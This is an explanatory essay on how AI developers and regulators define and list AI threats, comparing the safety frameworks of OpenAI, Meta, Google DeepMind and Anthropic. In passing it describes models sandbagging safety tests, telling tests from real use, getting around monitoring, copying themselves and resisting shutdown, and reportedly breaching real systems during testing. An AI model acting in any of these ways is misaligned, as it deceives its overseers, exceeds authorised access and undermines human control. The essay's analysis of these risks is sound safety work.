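# Defining AI Threats While AI Capabilities Change

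## What an AI threat is, and why its definition goes out of date

An AI threat is a specific way in which an artificial intelligence system, or someone using it, could cause serious harm. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable systems have published documents naming the threats they test for and the point at which they will act. California has written part of this practice into law, and the European Union has put part of it into a code of practice. Much of the wording in the companies' documents concerns abilities that no system had at the time of writing, so the companies have had to revise it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the research organisation METR, shows that Google DeepMind's document had reached its third version by December 2025 and OpenAI's its second. A revision may reflect better knowledge of a danger or merely suit the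 company that made it, and readers often cannot tell which from the text alone.

### Hazard, threat, risk and threat model

Different professions use the basic terms differently. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned synthesis of research, defines a hazard as any event or activity that has the potential to cause harm, and a risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Its glossary explains threat modelling but has no entry for "threat" itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could damage an organisation through its information systems. This is close to the report's definition of a hazard, yet NIST also gives "negative risk" as a synonym for "threat". A narrower sense of "threat" keeps the terms apart, and an example helps to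 explain it.

For example, an AI system might read a program's code and find vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. The hazard is the activity of searching software for weaknesses quickly and cheaply by machine. This need not cause harm, since a software company can run the system on its own product and repair the flaws it finds.

A threat is more specific than a hazard. A criminal group could use the system to find an unknown flaw in the software that hospitals use for patient records, lock the records, and demand a ransom. Or an engineer could tell the system to test one company's server, and the system could go on to access a supplier's machines without the supplier's permission. Both threats come from the same hazard, but a safeguard against one may do nothing to prevent the other.

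A threat model describes, step by step, how the harm would happen. In the hospital case, the group obtains an account, gets around the system's refusals, has the system find a flaw, writes a program to exploit it or has the system write one, and enters the hospital's network before the hospital has installed a fix. The threat model also records what the AI contributes, which here is the discovery of the flaw, perhaps the attack program, and little else. The developer can use the threat model to decide what to test and to see where other people could stop the attack.

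Risk adds likelihood and size. NIST defines it as the level of impact given the potential impact of a threat and the likelihood of that threat occurring. If p₁ to p₅ stand for the chance that each of the five steps succeeds, given that the earlier ones did, then a crude measure is

risk = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × loss.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI system raises the chance of finding a flaw from 1 in 50 to 1 in 5. The risk grows tenfold. If hospitals then install repairs fast enough to cut the chance of getting in from 1 in 2 to 1 in 20, the risk returns to its original level, even though the repairs changed neither the threat nor what the system can do.

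Nobody can currently fill in such a formula with much confidence. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an association of leading developers, describes risk estimates for advanced AI as mostly qualitative. Where numbers exist, they often come from consulting experts, whereas nuclear engineers can use component failure records.

### Capability and intent

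Defence analysts have a shorter formula. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces an adage she had met as an analyst to a paper of 1958 by J. David Singer, who wrote it as

threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent.

Because the two terms multiply, the perceived threat is zero if either term is zero. An adversary without weapons is not perceived as a threat, and neither is a well-armed friend. Singer's paper was about Cold War disarmament, and it concluded that states should transfer their weapons to the custody of the United Nations. Greenhough observes that the threat Singer had in mind ended through a loss of intent instead, when the Soviet Union fell. Both terms are also an observer's estimates of an adversary, and they can be wrong.

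The formula works fairly well for deliberate misuse of AI. The criminal group has the intent but lacks the skill, which the system supplies. Developers largely reason this way. The Frontier Model Forum describes threat modelling as working out how hostile actors might use advanced AI. It notes that AI developers concentrate on misuse more than the aviation industry does, where engineers mainly guard against unintended failure.

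Even so, intent is hard to estimate for a product available to the public. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and no developer can judge what each of them wants. It is prudent to assume that some of them mean harm. Under that assumption, intent is roughly the same for every publicly available model, and the threat from each model differs mainly because of its capability. This is probably one reason developers usually base their commitments on what a model can do rather than on who is likely to use it.

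The formula fails more seriously when nobody intends harm. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and only malicious use requires a person with bad intentions. If the flaw-finding system crashes a hospital's server during a routine check, intent is zero, so the threat is also zero under Singer's formula. Systemic risks such as labour market disruption can arise from millions of people using AI for ordinary purposes.

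One could try to keep the formula by attributing intent to the AI system itself. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. A propensity is a tendency that testers can look for in behaviour, without deciding whether the system wants anything. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the European code of practice requires developers to define levels of risk in terms of a model's capabilities and allows them to add its propensities.

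Capability times propensity covers the system that strays into a supplier's machines, but not harm caused by incompetence. If a system overlooks a flaw and leaves a hospital believing its software is sound, the harm comes from a lack of capability, and more capability would reduce the danger. Capability times propensity also misses harms that come from the combined use of many systems, none of which behaves badly. Singer's formula leaves out too much to define an AI threat and is best kept as a tool for analysing misuse.

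### The parts of a safety framework

A safety framework is a published document in which a developer lists the severe dangers it tests for and explains what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic introduced the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed later that year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined them later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

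A framework starts with a list of dangers, which each company chooses by its own criteria. The most common are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. For each danger, the company develops one or more threat models and uses them to set a capability threshold, which describes an ability that requires stronger safeguards once a model has it. The framework also includes tests for that ability and the safeguards to apply if a model has it.

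The developer of the flaw-finding system might list cyberattack as a danger and set its threshold at the ability to break into well-defended networks without expert help. It would test the model on programs with hidden flaws and try hard to draw out its best performance, since a less thorough test would underestimate it. If the model succeeded, the developer would have to guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft and restrict what users could do with it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a model that crosses the capability threshold must also meet a standard for release or further training with the safeguards in place. If it falls short, the developer holds it back.

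The document as a whole has an if-then form. If a model has a certain capability, the company will take a certain action. The definition of a threat is therefore spread over several parts of the document, which go out of date at different rates. Cyberattacks may belong on the list for decades, but a test in which models look for flaws in programs becomes useless once every new model finds them all.

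The frameworks also differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests. All twelve in METR's comparison provide for their own revision, but only nine set capability thresholds, eight state conditions for halting development, and seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities in testing.

### Four reasons for revising a definition

A definition can go out of date because a listed danger becomes real. Developers listed cyberattacks as something a future model might make easier. Bengio and colleagues now cite security analyses by AI companies which report that malicious actors and state-associated groups use AI tools in their operations. Wording that only warns of a possibility therefore no longer separates the models that need stronger safeguards from the rest. The European code requires developers to define at least one level of risk that the model has not yet reached, so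 they have to add levels as models improve.

A new kind of harm may also appear. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts weapons and cyberattacks, which have historical precedents, with "entirely novel" dangers from autonomous behaviour, such as a system pursuing objectives that emerged in training and that nobody programmed. An existing list of threats may have no definition to adjust for such a danger, so someone has to notice the gap and then devise a test without past cases to learn from.

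Sometimes a definition goes out of date because the circumstances around a model change. A company prevents less harm by withholding a model with a dangerous ability once a rival has released an equally capable one without safeguards. Changes in defences also affect the threat, as with the hospitals' faster repairs. The dangers change with use too, because a model that people consulted for advice presents different dangers once they give it their passwords and let it work unsupervised. These changes can support a looser definition as well as a stricter one.

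Finally, knowledge and standards can change while the systems do not. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a *UCLA Law Review* article on how societies manage dangerous technologies, gives the example of chlorofluorocarbons, whose chemistry did not change when Molina and Rowland discovered in the 1970s that they destroy the ozone layer. Similarly, an AI model's good result on a safety test becomes less reassuring once researchers learn that models can tell tests from real use, even if the model itself has not changed. Bengio and colleagues say it has become more common for models to make this distinction. Public tolerance for risk can also shift without any change in the technology.

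Outsiders can check a company's reason for a revision, but the evidence they need depends on the reason. If the company says it relaxed a safeguard because a competitor had already released a similar model, outsiders can look at that model. If it says it now understands the danger better, they need to see the research.

### Open texture

Better drafting would prevent some of these revisions, but in 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave a reason to think it could not prevent all of them. He called the problem open texture. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, say that a term has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the term's established use nor the facts about the object determine whether the term applies. Waismann imagined a creature that looks and purrs like a cat and then grows to a gigantic size, or returns from the dead. Nobody has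 settled whether to call such a creature a strange cat or a new species, because nobody has needed to.

Open texture differs from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people can fix this by agreeing to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. In Waismann's words, "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot." The drafter of a rule can sharpen a known boundary, but cannot foresee every kind of doubtful case that will arise.

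Shapiro and Roberts discuss Simon Blackburn's example of a word that new technology made unclear. People used "mother" on the assumption that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. The word was not vague, but once medicine could separate the two roles, the old usage did not settle which woman was the real mother. Shapiro and Roberts describe three repairs: the community can decide the new case one way or the other, let the word have several senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother".

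Definitions of AI threats rest on similar assumptions. Many thresholds concern the help that a model gives to a person with little training, which assumes that the person does the work and the model assists. If the person types one sentence and the model does everything else, it is unclear whether the model is still helping a novice or has become the attacker. A framework may well put assistance and autonomous action in separate categories, with different tests and safeguards. Its developers could then assign the case to one category, apply both, or create a new one.

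The best-known illustration in law is a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park, which H.L.A. Hart devised in a 1957 lecture. Hart argued that the rule plainly excludes a car, but that it is unclear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, summarises Hart's view as a core of clear applications surrounded by a penumbra of uncertainty. Lon Fuller's reply to the lecture, *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), argued that even the core is uncertain. If local people wanted to mount a military truck in the park as a war memorial, the truck would clearly be a vehicle, but whether the rule forbids it seems to depend on the rule's purpose.

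Reading a rule in light of its purpose, as Fuller proposed, can either narrow or extend a rule about AI. A model that breaks into a copy of a network, built by its developer to train defenders, may meet the wording of a cyberattack threshold without posing the danger the threshold was meant to address. Purpose can also extend a rule to a danger that its wording fails to describe. In Hart's park, visitors don't decide what counts as a vehicle, but in a voluntary framework the company that must obey the rule usually also interprets its purpose.

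*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* argues that Waismann does not properly separate whether a word applies from whether anyone can know that it does, and that he seems to think only definitions can draw boundaries. If practice also draws boundaries, worked examples and a record of past rulings may settle more doubtful cases than a longer definition would. Other philosophers exempt terms like "gold", whose limits scientists can discover, from open texture. This exemption might also cover "pathogen", but it is hard to see what experiment would discover the limits of "severe harm" or "meaningful assistance", which are classifications people make for their own purposes.

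Because of open texture, any list of AI threats may meet a case that its wording does not settle, and somebody will need the authority to decide it. Open texture does not excuse vague drafting, which more exact rules can fix. It also explains only some of the revisions that companies make. Often the wording applies clearly, but the threshold is in the wrong place or the danger is missing from the list.

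### Collingridge's dilemma

The other difficulty is timing, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described in 1980. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes him as saying that early in a technology's life, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow, because businesses have invested in the technology and people have arranged their lives around it.

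AI seems to present both problems in Collingridge's dilemma at once, because its risks are still poorly understood and it is already hard to dislodge. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes slowly, so acting early can entrench ineffective measures and waiting can leave society exposed. In some countries more than half the population already uses AI, and developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. Collingridge describes the technology becoming entrenched, and Bengio and colleagues add that an early remedy can too. A definition written into law before the risks are understood can become hard to change if, for example, firms have built their compliance around it.

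*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that forty years of experience refute the strongest form of Collingridge's dilemma, in which control is impossible. Aviation is very safe, and the article argues, more controversially, that civilian nuclear power is too. Societies have done best when a new technology caused harm through a familiar mechanism, or when engineers could build precautions into a few facilities. They have done worse with newly discovered mechanisms of harm, with harms that depend heavily on how people respond to an invention, and with technologies so diffuse that one name covers very different activities. The article counts artificial intelligence among these diffuse technologies and warns that regulators who define them clumsily invite evasion, as happened when researchers evaded early attempts to ban cloning.

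On this account, some AI threats should be easier to manage than others. Computer intrusion is an old mechanism, and a new tool for finding flaws does not change what a break-in is. A system that pursues its own objectives would be a new mechanism, and the article's history suggests that managing it would involve delay and quarrelling. The comparison is limited because the article's successes mostly involved pollutants and materials that inspectors could measure, whereas criminal groups change their tactics in response to regulation. Precautions at a few facilities are also less useful once a developer has released a model's weights for anyone to download, since later rule changes will not reach the copies.

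Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct, keeping a range of technical options open, and continually searching for error. This supports those who want definitions of AI threats to be revisable, because a definition fixed early leaves out what its authors did not yet know. But his account of entrenchment also supports those who want them fixed, because revision usually comes late, when a company has spent heavily on a model and has the strongest motive to find the old definition too strict.

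In an if-then commitment, a developer decides how it will respond to a danger before it knows whether the danger will arrive and before it has a finished product to protect. The Frontier Model Forum recommends these commitments as a way to avoid both spending on safeguards too early and applying them too late. But a developer can write a condition only for a danger it has already thought of, and it generally keeps the power to rewrite the condition when one of its models is about to meet it.

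## Deciding which dangers go on the list

Most of a safety framework depends on its list of dangers. If a danger isn't on the list, the developer can still ban harmful uses in its terms of service or close the accounts of people who attempt them, but no test result requires the developer to delay anything.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research, including research on the system itself. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the first version's list, moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a secondary list, and split up a broad category called model autonomy, of which only self-improvement remained a tracked category. It also published the criteria it used to make these decisions.

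### Five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI says Meta's February 2025 framework partly informed these criteria. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced that document in April 2026, uses four criteria that are nearly the same as OpenAI's. The Frontier Model Forum lists four similar features to explain why frameworks cover only some risks.

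| OpenAI | Meta | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path to severe harm | Plausible: the same, with at least one scenario that testers can simulate | Credible pathway to extreme harm, even an unlikely one |
| Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them | No separate criterion | No separate criterion |
| Severe: thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | Catastrophic: large-scale, devastating, potentially irreversible | Severe harm to many people, or tens of billions of dollars lost |
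| Net new: existing tools cannot produce the outcome without frontier AI | Net new | Heightened marginal risk |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Instantaneous or irremediable | Velocity and irreversibility |

A company can usually release a product, watch for trouble and correct it. The Forum argues that this works badly when the harm would be enormous and might arrive before anyone could react. The developer then has to prepare in advance, and it cannot do that for every conceivable harm. The Forum adds that most jurisdictions acknowledge the dangers on these lists, while people's views of other AI risks may vary with their culture. That makes the listed dangers easier to govern by engineering methods, but even a very large danger can stay off the list because people disagree about it.

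The plausibility criterion excludes few dangers, because the Forum accepts unlikely risks if the possible harm is great enough, and an imaginative analyst can trace a path from a capable AI system to almost any disaster. The criterion is harder to apply when the path is unknown. OpenAI tracks self-improvement because it could accelerate AI capabilities rapidly and in ways that are hard to track, with consequences that OpenAI calls hard to predict. Meta says that many of the harms that could follow a loss of control over AI may not be reasonably foreseeable. Both companies list these dangers anyway, so in practice they don't require the last steps of the path to be known.

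Numerical thresholds for severity differ widely. Suppose an attack on a payments network costs $20 billion and kills nobody. That loss meets the Forum's threshold of tens of billions of dollars but falls short of the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. It also exceeds the $1 billion threshold in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that the company wrote to satisfy legal requirements. That document also counts any incident with more than 50 deaths. The two OpenAI documents also differ in how they count losses. If fraudsters used AI to take $5,000 each from 40 million people, the $200 billion total could meet the definition in the *Preparedness Framework*. But the $1 billion threshold applies to losses from one incident, and no single theft would come near it.

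Whether a harm is net new depends on how it is described. OpenAI asks whether the outcome was possible at that scale, for that actor or at that cost with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. Fraud and propaganda are both old, but patient, personal fraud against millions of people at once may be new. So is propaganda delivered through a separate conversation with each voter. A drafter who includes scale and cost in the description will usually find something new, even when the general type of harm is familiar.

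The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable follows most directly from the Forum's rationale, since a slow and reversible harm leaves time to respond. Meta says it handles gradual or partly remediable harms through other safety processes. But whether a harm counts as slow depends on who has to respond. A five-year decline in the reliability of public information is slow compared with a cyberattack but quick for legislators. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists harmful manipulation but cites the slower pace of the harm as a reason against the most expensive security measures. This seems the better use of the criterion, because a slow danger gets a lighter response but stays on the list.

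### The case for and against "measurable"

OpenAI's remaining criterion requires tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". Unlike the other four, which concern the danger itself, this criterion concerns what testers currently know how to do. Neither Meta nor the Forum lists it separately, although Meta partly covers it under plausibility by requiring scenarios that testers can simulate.

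There is a good argument for listing only dangers that can be tested for. In a framework, a company promises to act when a model reaches a certain capability, so someone has to be able to tell when that has happened. Suppose a company lists "erosion of trust in institutions" and promises stronger safeguards once a model can cause it. Without a test, nobody can say whether the newest model has reached that point. The company will probably do nothing until public criticism forces it to, and in the meantime readers will believe that it is keeping watch. Testing staff and money are also limited, so any spent on vague entries are unavailable for dangers that testers could detect.

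The objection is that a danger doesn't shrink because the tests for it are immature. A measurability requirement also gives the company some control over its own obligations, since the company decides how much to spend on developing the missing test. And some capabilities make measurement harder as they grow. For example, a model that is good at sandbagging, which means performing worse in a safety test than it would in real use, will produce reassuring results. If OpenAI applied the criterion strictly, it would have less reason to track sandbagging as models got better at it.

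Part of the disagreement comes from treating all measurement as equally demanding. Testers may need long, realistic trials to show that a model has a dangerous capability, but they may need only an easy task that every dangerous model could do to show that it lacks the capability. Meta gives an example in its discussion of physical autonomy, the danger that an AI system could direct machines such as swarms of drones to injure people. If a model cannot fly a simulated drone from down the street to a particular piece of furniture in a house, Meta might conclude that it could not carry out such an attack in the real world, even without an accurate measure of drone warfare.

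A company could therefore list an immature danger, test models on an easy task that any dangerous model could do, and treat those that pass as possibly dangerous. OpenAI says it has done something similar with dangers already on its list, treating models as past a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. But easy tests become less useful as models improve. Once every new model can fly the simulated drone, the company must either apply strong safeguards to all of them indefinitely or develop the more exact test that it lacked at the start. Even so, the approach gives the company time to do the research and a reason to do it. "Measurable" would be easier to defend as a criterion if it required only a crude test of this kind.

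### Nuclear and radiological weapons

The stricter criterion can keep even a severe danger off the list, as OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons shows. OpenAI removed nuclear risks from its tracked categories, although it says they are probably substantially more severe and that it will therefore prioritise research on them. One reason it gives is that building a working weapon requires fissile material, specialised equipment and ballistics, which a chatbot cannot provide. The other is that the necessary knowledge is classified, so nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting.

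These reasons support different conclusions. If the main obstacle is the material, better advice from an AI model adds little to the danger, and a company can reasonably leave it off the list. Meta makes this argument, saying that access to materials limits nuclear risk more than access to expert knowledge does. If the obstacle is secrecy, the danger may be as large as before, but the company cannot see it. In that case, it makes sense to ask people with security clearances to do the testing. OpenAI says it will work with US national security officials on how to assess the risk.

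The argument about materials also applies poorly to radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive substances and need neither a nuclear explosion nor a missile. OpenAI calls nuclear and radiological risks related but distinct, and moved them together. Google DeepMind has kept both in the same category as chemical and biological threats. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has a category named for all four, but its upper capability tiers mention only biological and chemical threats, so a listed danger may have no threshold that applies to it.

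### Secondary lists

OpenAI has what it calls research categories for dangers that don't meet its criteria but might still contribute to severe harm. It promises to develop threat models and tests for them, to share summaries of its findings where feasible, and to review them periodically. In April 2025 there were five: nuclear and radiological capabilities, sandbagging, long-range autonomy, autonomous replication and adaptation, and undermining safeguards. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without human direction. Autonomous replication is a model's ability to copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire the resources to keep running.

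Some of these categories have consequences even without thresholds. For long-range autonomy, OpenAI requires a report on its safeguards against a misaligned model once a model has reached a high level in a tracked category. For sandbagging, it proposes either to find a testing method that overcomes the problem or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's real ability. The second option comes close to letting OpenAI act on a capability it hasn't measured. For autonomous replication, the listed response is to make it a tracked category. But OpenAI sets no deadline for a research category to become a tracked category or be dropped, so a danger can remain a research category for as long as the company considers the science unready.

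Google DeepMind's intermediate list adds earlier thresholds within subjects the company already lists, whereas OpenAI's research categories hold whole subjects that are not ready for thresholds. Google DeepMind already had "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels", which cover significant harm at a lower level of ability. A model that reaches a tracked level receives a risk assessment and proportionate safeguards, but the company does not have to write the safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough) that a critical level requires.

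Google DeepMind has set only two tracked levels so far. A model reaches the first when it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant but not severe chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. It reaches the second, which covers stealth and situational awareness, when it understands its surroundings and can get around basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, the company cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control.

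*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review published on Substack, welcomes the earlier warning but finds both definitions inadequate. The weapons level differs from the critical level above it only in using "significant" instead of "severe", and the company does not explain how to tell the two apart. The reviewer calls the stealth definition notably vague and cannot tell which tests would show that a model had reached it. This supports OpenAI's worry about listing dangers before the tests are ready. Still, the stealth level places the burden of proof on the developer, so even a vague threshold may do more good than a research category with none.

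### Manipulation

The lists disagree most about AI systems that change what people believe and do. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories, saying that such risks do not meet its definition of severe harm or its criteria. It did not say which criteria persuasion fails. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide remedies, and mentioned its work on standards and state legislation for tracing the origin of AI-generated content. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, says that OpenAI will deal with persuasion through limits on political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

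None of these measures commits OpenAI to testing how persuasive a model is before release and withholding it if it is too persuasive. A rule against political campaigning applies to customers, and an investigation begins after someone has started to misuse the product. The Model Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI wants. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company reorganised it in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and human agency, and admitted that current models do not yet fully reflect the new version. thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected at the time that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

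Five months after OpenAI's decision, Google DeepMind made the opposite choice. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, which Flynn, King and Dragan said built on the company's research into how AI systems manipulate people. A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" through its exchanges with people where the stakes are high, and if additional severe harm could reasonably follow. Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

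In this definition, "systematically" excludes the occasional gullible user, and "behavior" excludes a change of opinion that leads to nothing. A researcher can get a reasonable measure of persuasion in one setting by randomly assigning people to talk with a model or read something neutral, then comparing their opinions. It is much harder to estimate how many deaths or dollars in losses follow from a given shift in opinion. Persuasive ability is therefore measurable in the ordinary sense, but it may fail OpenAI's requirement that the test track severe harm closely. Google DeepMind's definition also lacks a measured link to severe harm, and the company chose to list the danger first and work on that link afterwards.

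OpenAI addressed manipulation again in May 2026, this time in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026). It presented the framework as an explanation of how its practices meet California's law and the European code of practice, which lists harmful manipulation as a risk. OpenAI defines manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference. The framework sets capability tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but not for manipulation, which OpenAI calls exploratory. The company prefers to monitor use after release because it considers pre-release tests a poor way to address many manipulation risks.

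That preference makes some sense, because a persuasive answer about taxation looks much the same whether it goes to a student preparing for a debate or to someone running a thousand false accounts. The difference is in the pattern of use, which a company can see only once people are using the model. But the company cannot monitor copies that other people run on their own machines, and it can detect a campaign only after it has begun. Testing the model before release could at least show how closely the company needs to monitor its use.

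Manipulation also appears in other categories as a means to harms that are easier to measure. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy includes successful social engineering, or tricking people into giving access or information. Meta lists large-scale fraud, including schemes in which criminals befriend victims over weeks before taking their money. A model's skill at winning trust matters in those cases because the financial loss is plain. Political manipulation has no such obvious measure of loss, which is probably a large part of why companies disagree about whether to list it.

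### Cyber operations

Cyber operations are easy to test by comparison, because a model either breaks into a practice network or it doesn't. Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all list them. Anthropic, which published the first safety framework, left them out when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report that the new version also removed radiological and nuclear risks, and that Anthropic didn't explain any of these changes. They suggest that Anthropic may have decided these dangers were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

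The change was smaller than it sounds. Williams and Freund note that cyber operations had never been a formal category in Anthropic's policy, only a capability under "active assessment". Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, so the policy does not list everything the company examines. The same revision added a category for high-stakes sabotage, in which a model with wide access to sensitive assets manipulates the training or deployment of later systems. This category could cover some intrusions by the model itself, but not a criminal's use of the model to attack a hospital.

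The omission looked worse in the months that followed. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level in any category. OpenAI takes this to mean that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* also reports that an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during testing.

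These events do not prove Anthropic wrong, because the companies may be answering different questions. Astra's result concerns what a model can do. A company could accept that result and still believe that cyberattacks, however common and costly, rarely do as much damage as a pandemic, because engineers can repair software and restore data. Google DeepMind similarly cites automated defence and social adaptation as reasons not to recommend higher security for models with dangerous cyber abilities.

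OpenAI's description of the threat offers a strong reply, however. A model that can escape its developer's restricted environment, or get past the software that monitors it, could compromise the developer's ability to track and reduce every other risk. On this view, cyber ability belongs on the list even if no single cyberattack would qualify as a catastrophe, because the tests and safeguards for biological weapons or self-improvement depend on containing the model. The breaches during testing are direct evidence for this concern. Anthropic may have an answer, perhaps in its new sabotage category, but when a company removes a danger from its list without giving a reason, outsiders can't tell whether it learned something or merely wanted a shorter list.

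### Starting from the outcome

OpenAI begins with a capability and asks whether it could lead to severe harm. Meta instead begins with the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, develops scenarios that could produce each one, and works out which capabilities or tendencies a model would need. It then tests for those. One outcome, for example, is large-scale casualties or financial loss from automated attacks on popular software. In the scenario, an AI system finds and exploits flaws that a team of human experts would need a month or more to find, and does so with much less money or time. Meta therefore tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in large, real programs.

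Meta argues for starting with outcomes because they stay relevant longer than capabilities do. People will want to prevent mass poisoning whatever AI systems can do next year, whereas a list of worrying abilities needs constant revision. Starting with outcomes also explains why Meta's list includes fraud. Someone who starts from large financial losses will soon think of scams, in which the criminal may never break into anything, while someone who starts from technical cyber capabilities will think of intrusion and malicious software.

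Meta's list has still changed. Its February 2025 framework did not include loss of control. The April 2026 version does, together with nuclear, radiological and physical autonomy risks as "emerging" subjects. The company says the tests for these emerging subjects are too immature to include them fully. Although Meta has no criterion called "measurable", immature testing keeps dangers off its main list, as it does at OpenAI.

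Loss of control also forced Meta to depart from its own method. It could not foresee the eventual harms, so it listed failures of human control: losing the ability to evaluate a system before release, and losing the ability to monitor it in operation. These are outcomes only in a loose sense, because they don't themselves hurt anyone. But listing them suggests a useful way to handle dangers whose final form is unknown. A developer may still be able to identify a protection whose failure would make a disaster possible, and test whether a model can defeat that protection.

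### Law and politics

OpenAI says that it considers legal and policy mandates and US government advice when it decides which dangers to track. Its two frameworks show how much these can matter. In 2025 it concluded that persuasion did not meet its criteria, but in 2026 it listed harmful manipulation in a document designed to meet legal requirements. It has announced no finding about manipulation that would explain the difference, and persuasion is still absent from the *Preparedness Framework*, which it describes as the foundation of its approach.

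Governments have also changed the scope of their own work. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it towards demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Neither government claimed that bias had become less harmful, but both chose to prioritise dangers that officials could present as matters of national security.

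Political influence of this kind can be legitimate. Elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide which harms a society should treat as most serious, and OpenAI might not have listed manipulation at all without legal pressure. But a political choice can look like a technical one. Whether a danger is "demonstrable" depends on which demonstrations someone has paid for, even though the word, like "measurable", seems to describe the danger itself. If governments stop funding research on a harm, the evidence about it will stay thin, and an official or company can later cite that as a reason to leave the harm off the list.

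Some safeguards depend less on which dangers are on the list. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how the company trains its most advanced models without live internet access and monitors every internal use in which they operate tools. OpenAI adopted these measures after the Hugging Face breach, but they also restrict a model even if nobody has thought to list its most dangerous ability.

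## Taxonomies of harm, and the harms they missed

A developer keeps its list of dangers short because each entry commits it to testing and safeguards. Academics, standards bodies and security specialists keep longer lists. Nobody has to withhold a model because of an entry on these lists, so they can include harms that are minor, gradual or hard to test for. The compilers organize hundreds of entries with a taxonomy, which sorts harms or threats into named categories. The categories can be based on the cause of a harm, the kind of damage, the technique an attacker uses, or the setting in which an AI system works. The choice matters because people tend to look for the harms their categories describe and to put anything else under the nearest heading.

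### How the main schemes sort harms

Peter Slattery and colleagues at MIT published the AI Risk Repository in August 2024. They found 43 existing classifications of AI risk, extracted 777 risks from them, and sorted each risk by cause and by subject. To sort by cause, they recorded whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is an expected result of pursuing some goal, and whether it happens before or after deployment. The seven subject areas are discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, human-computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and failures of AI systems themselves.

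Slattery and colleagues found that 65 per cent of the risks arose after deployment and only 10 per cent before it, so most writers on AI risk pictured the danger as beginning at release. The MIT team revises the repository by adding newly published classifications. In spring 2025 it created a subcategory for multi-agent risks, which come from AI systems interacting with one another. This method makes the repository thorough but slow to update, because a harm can enter only after someone publishes a classification that includes it.

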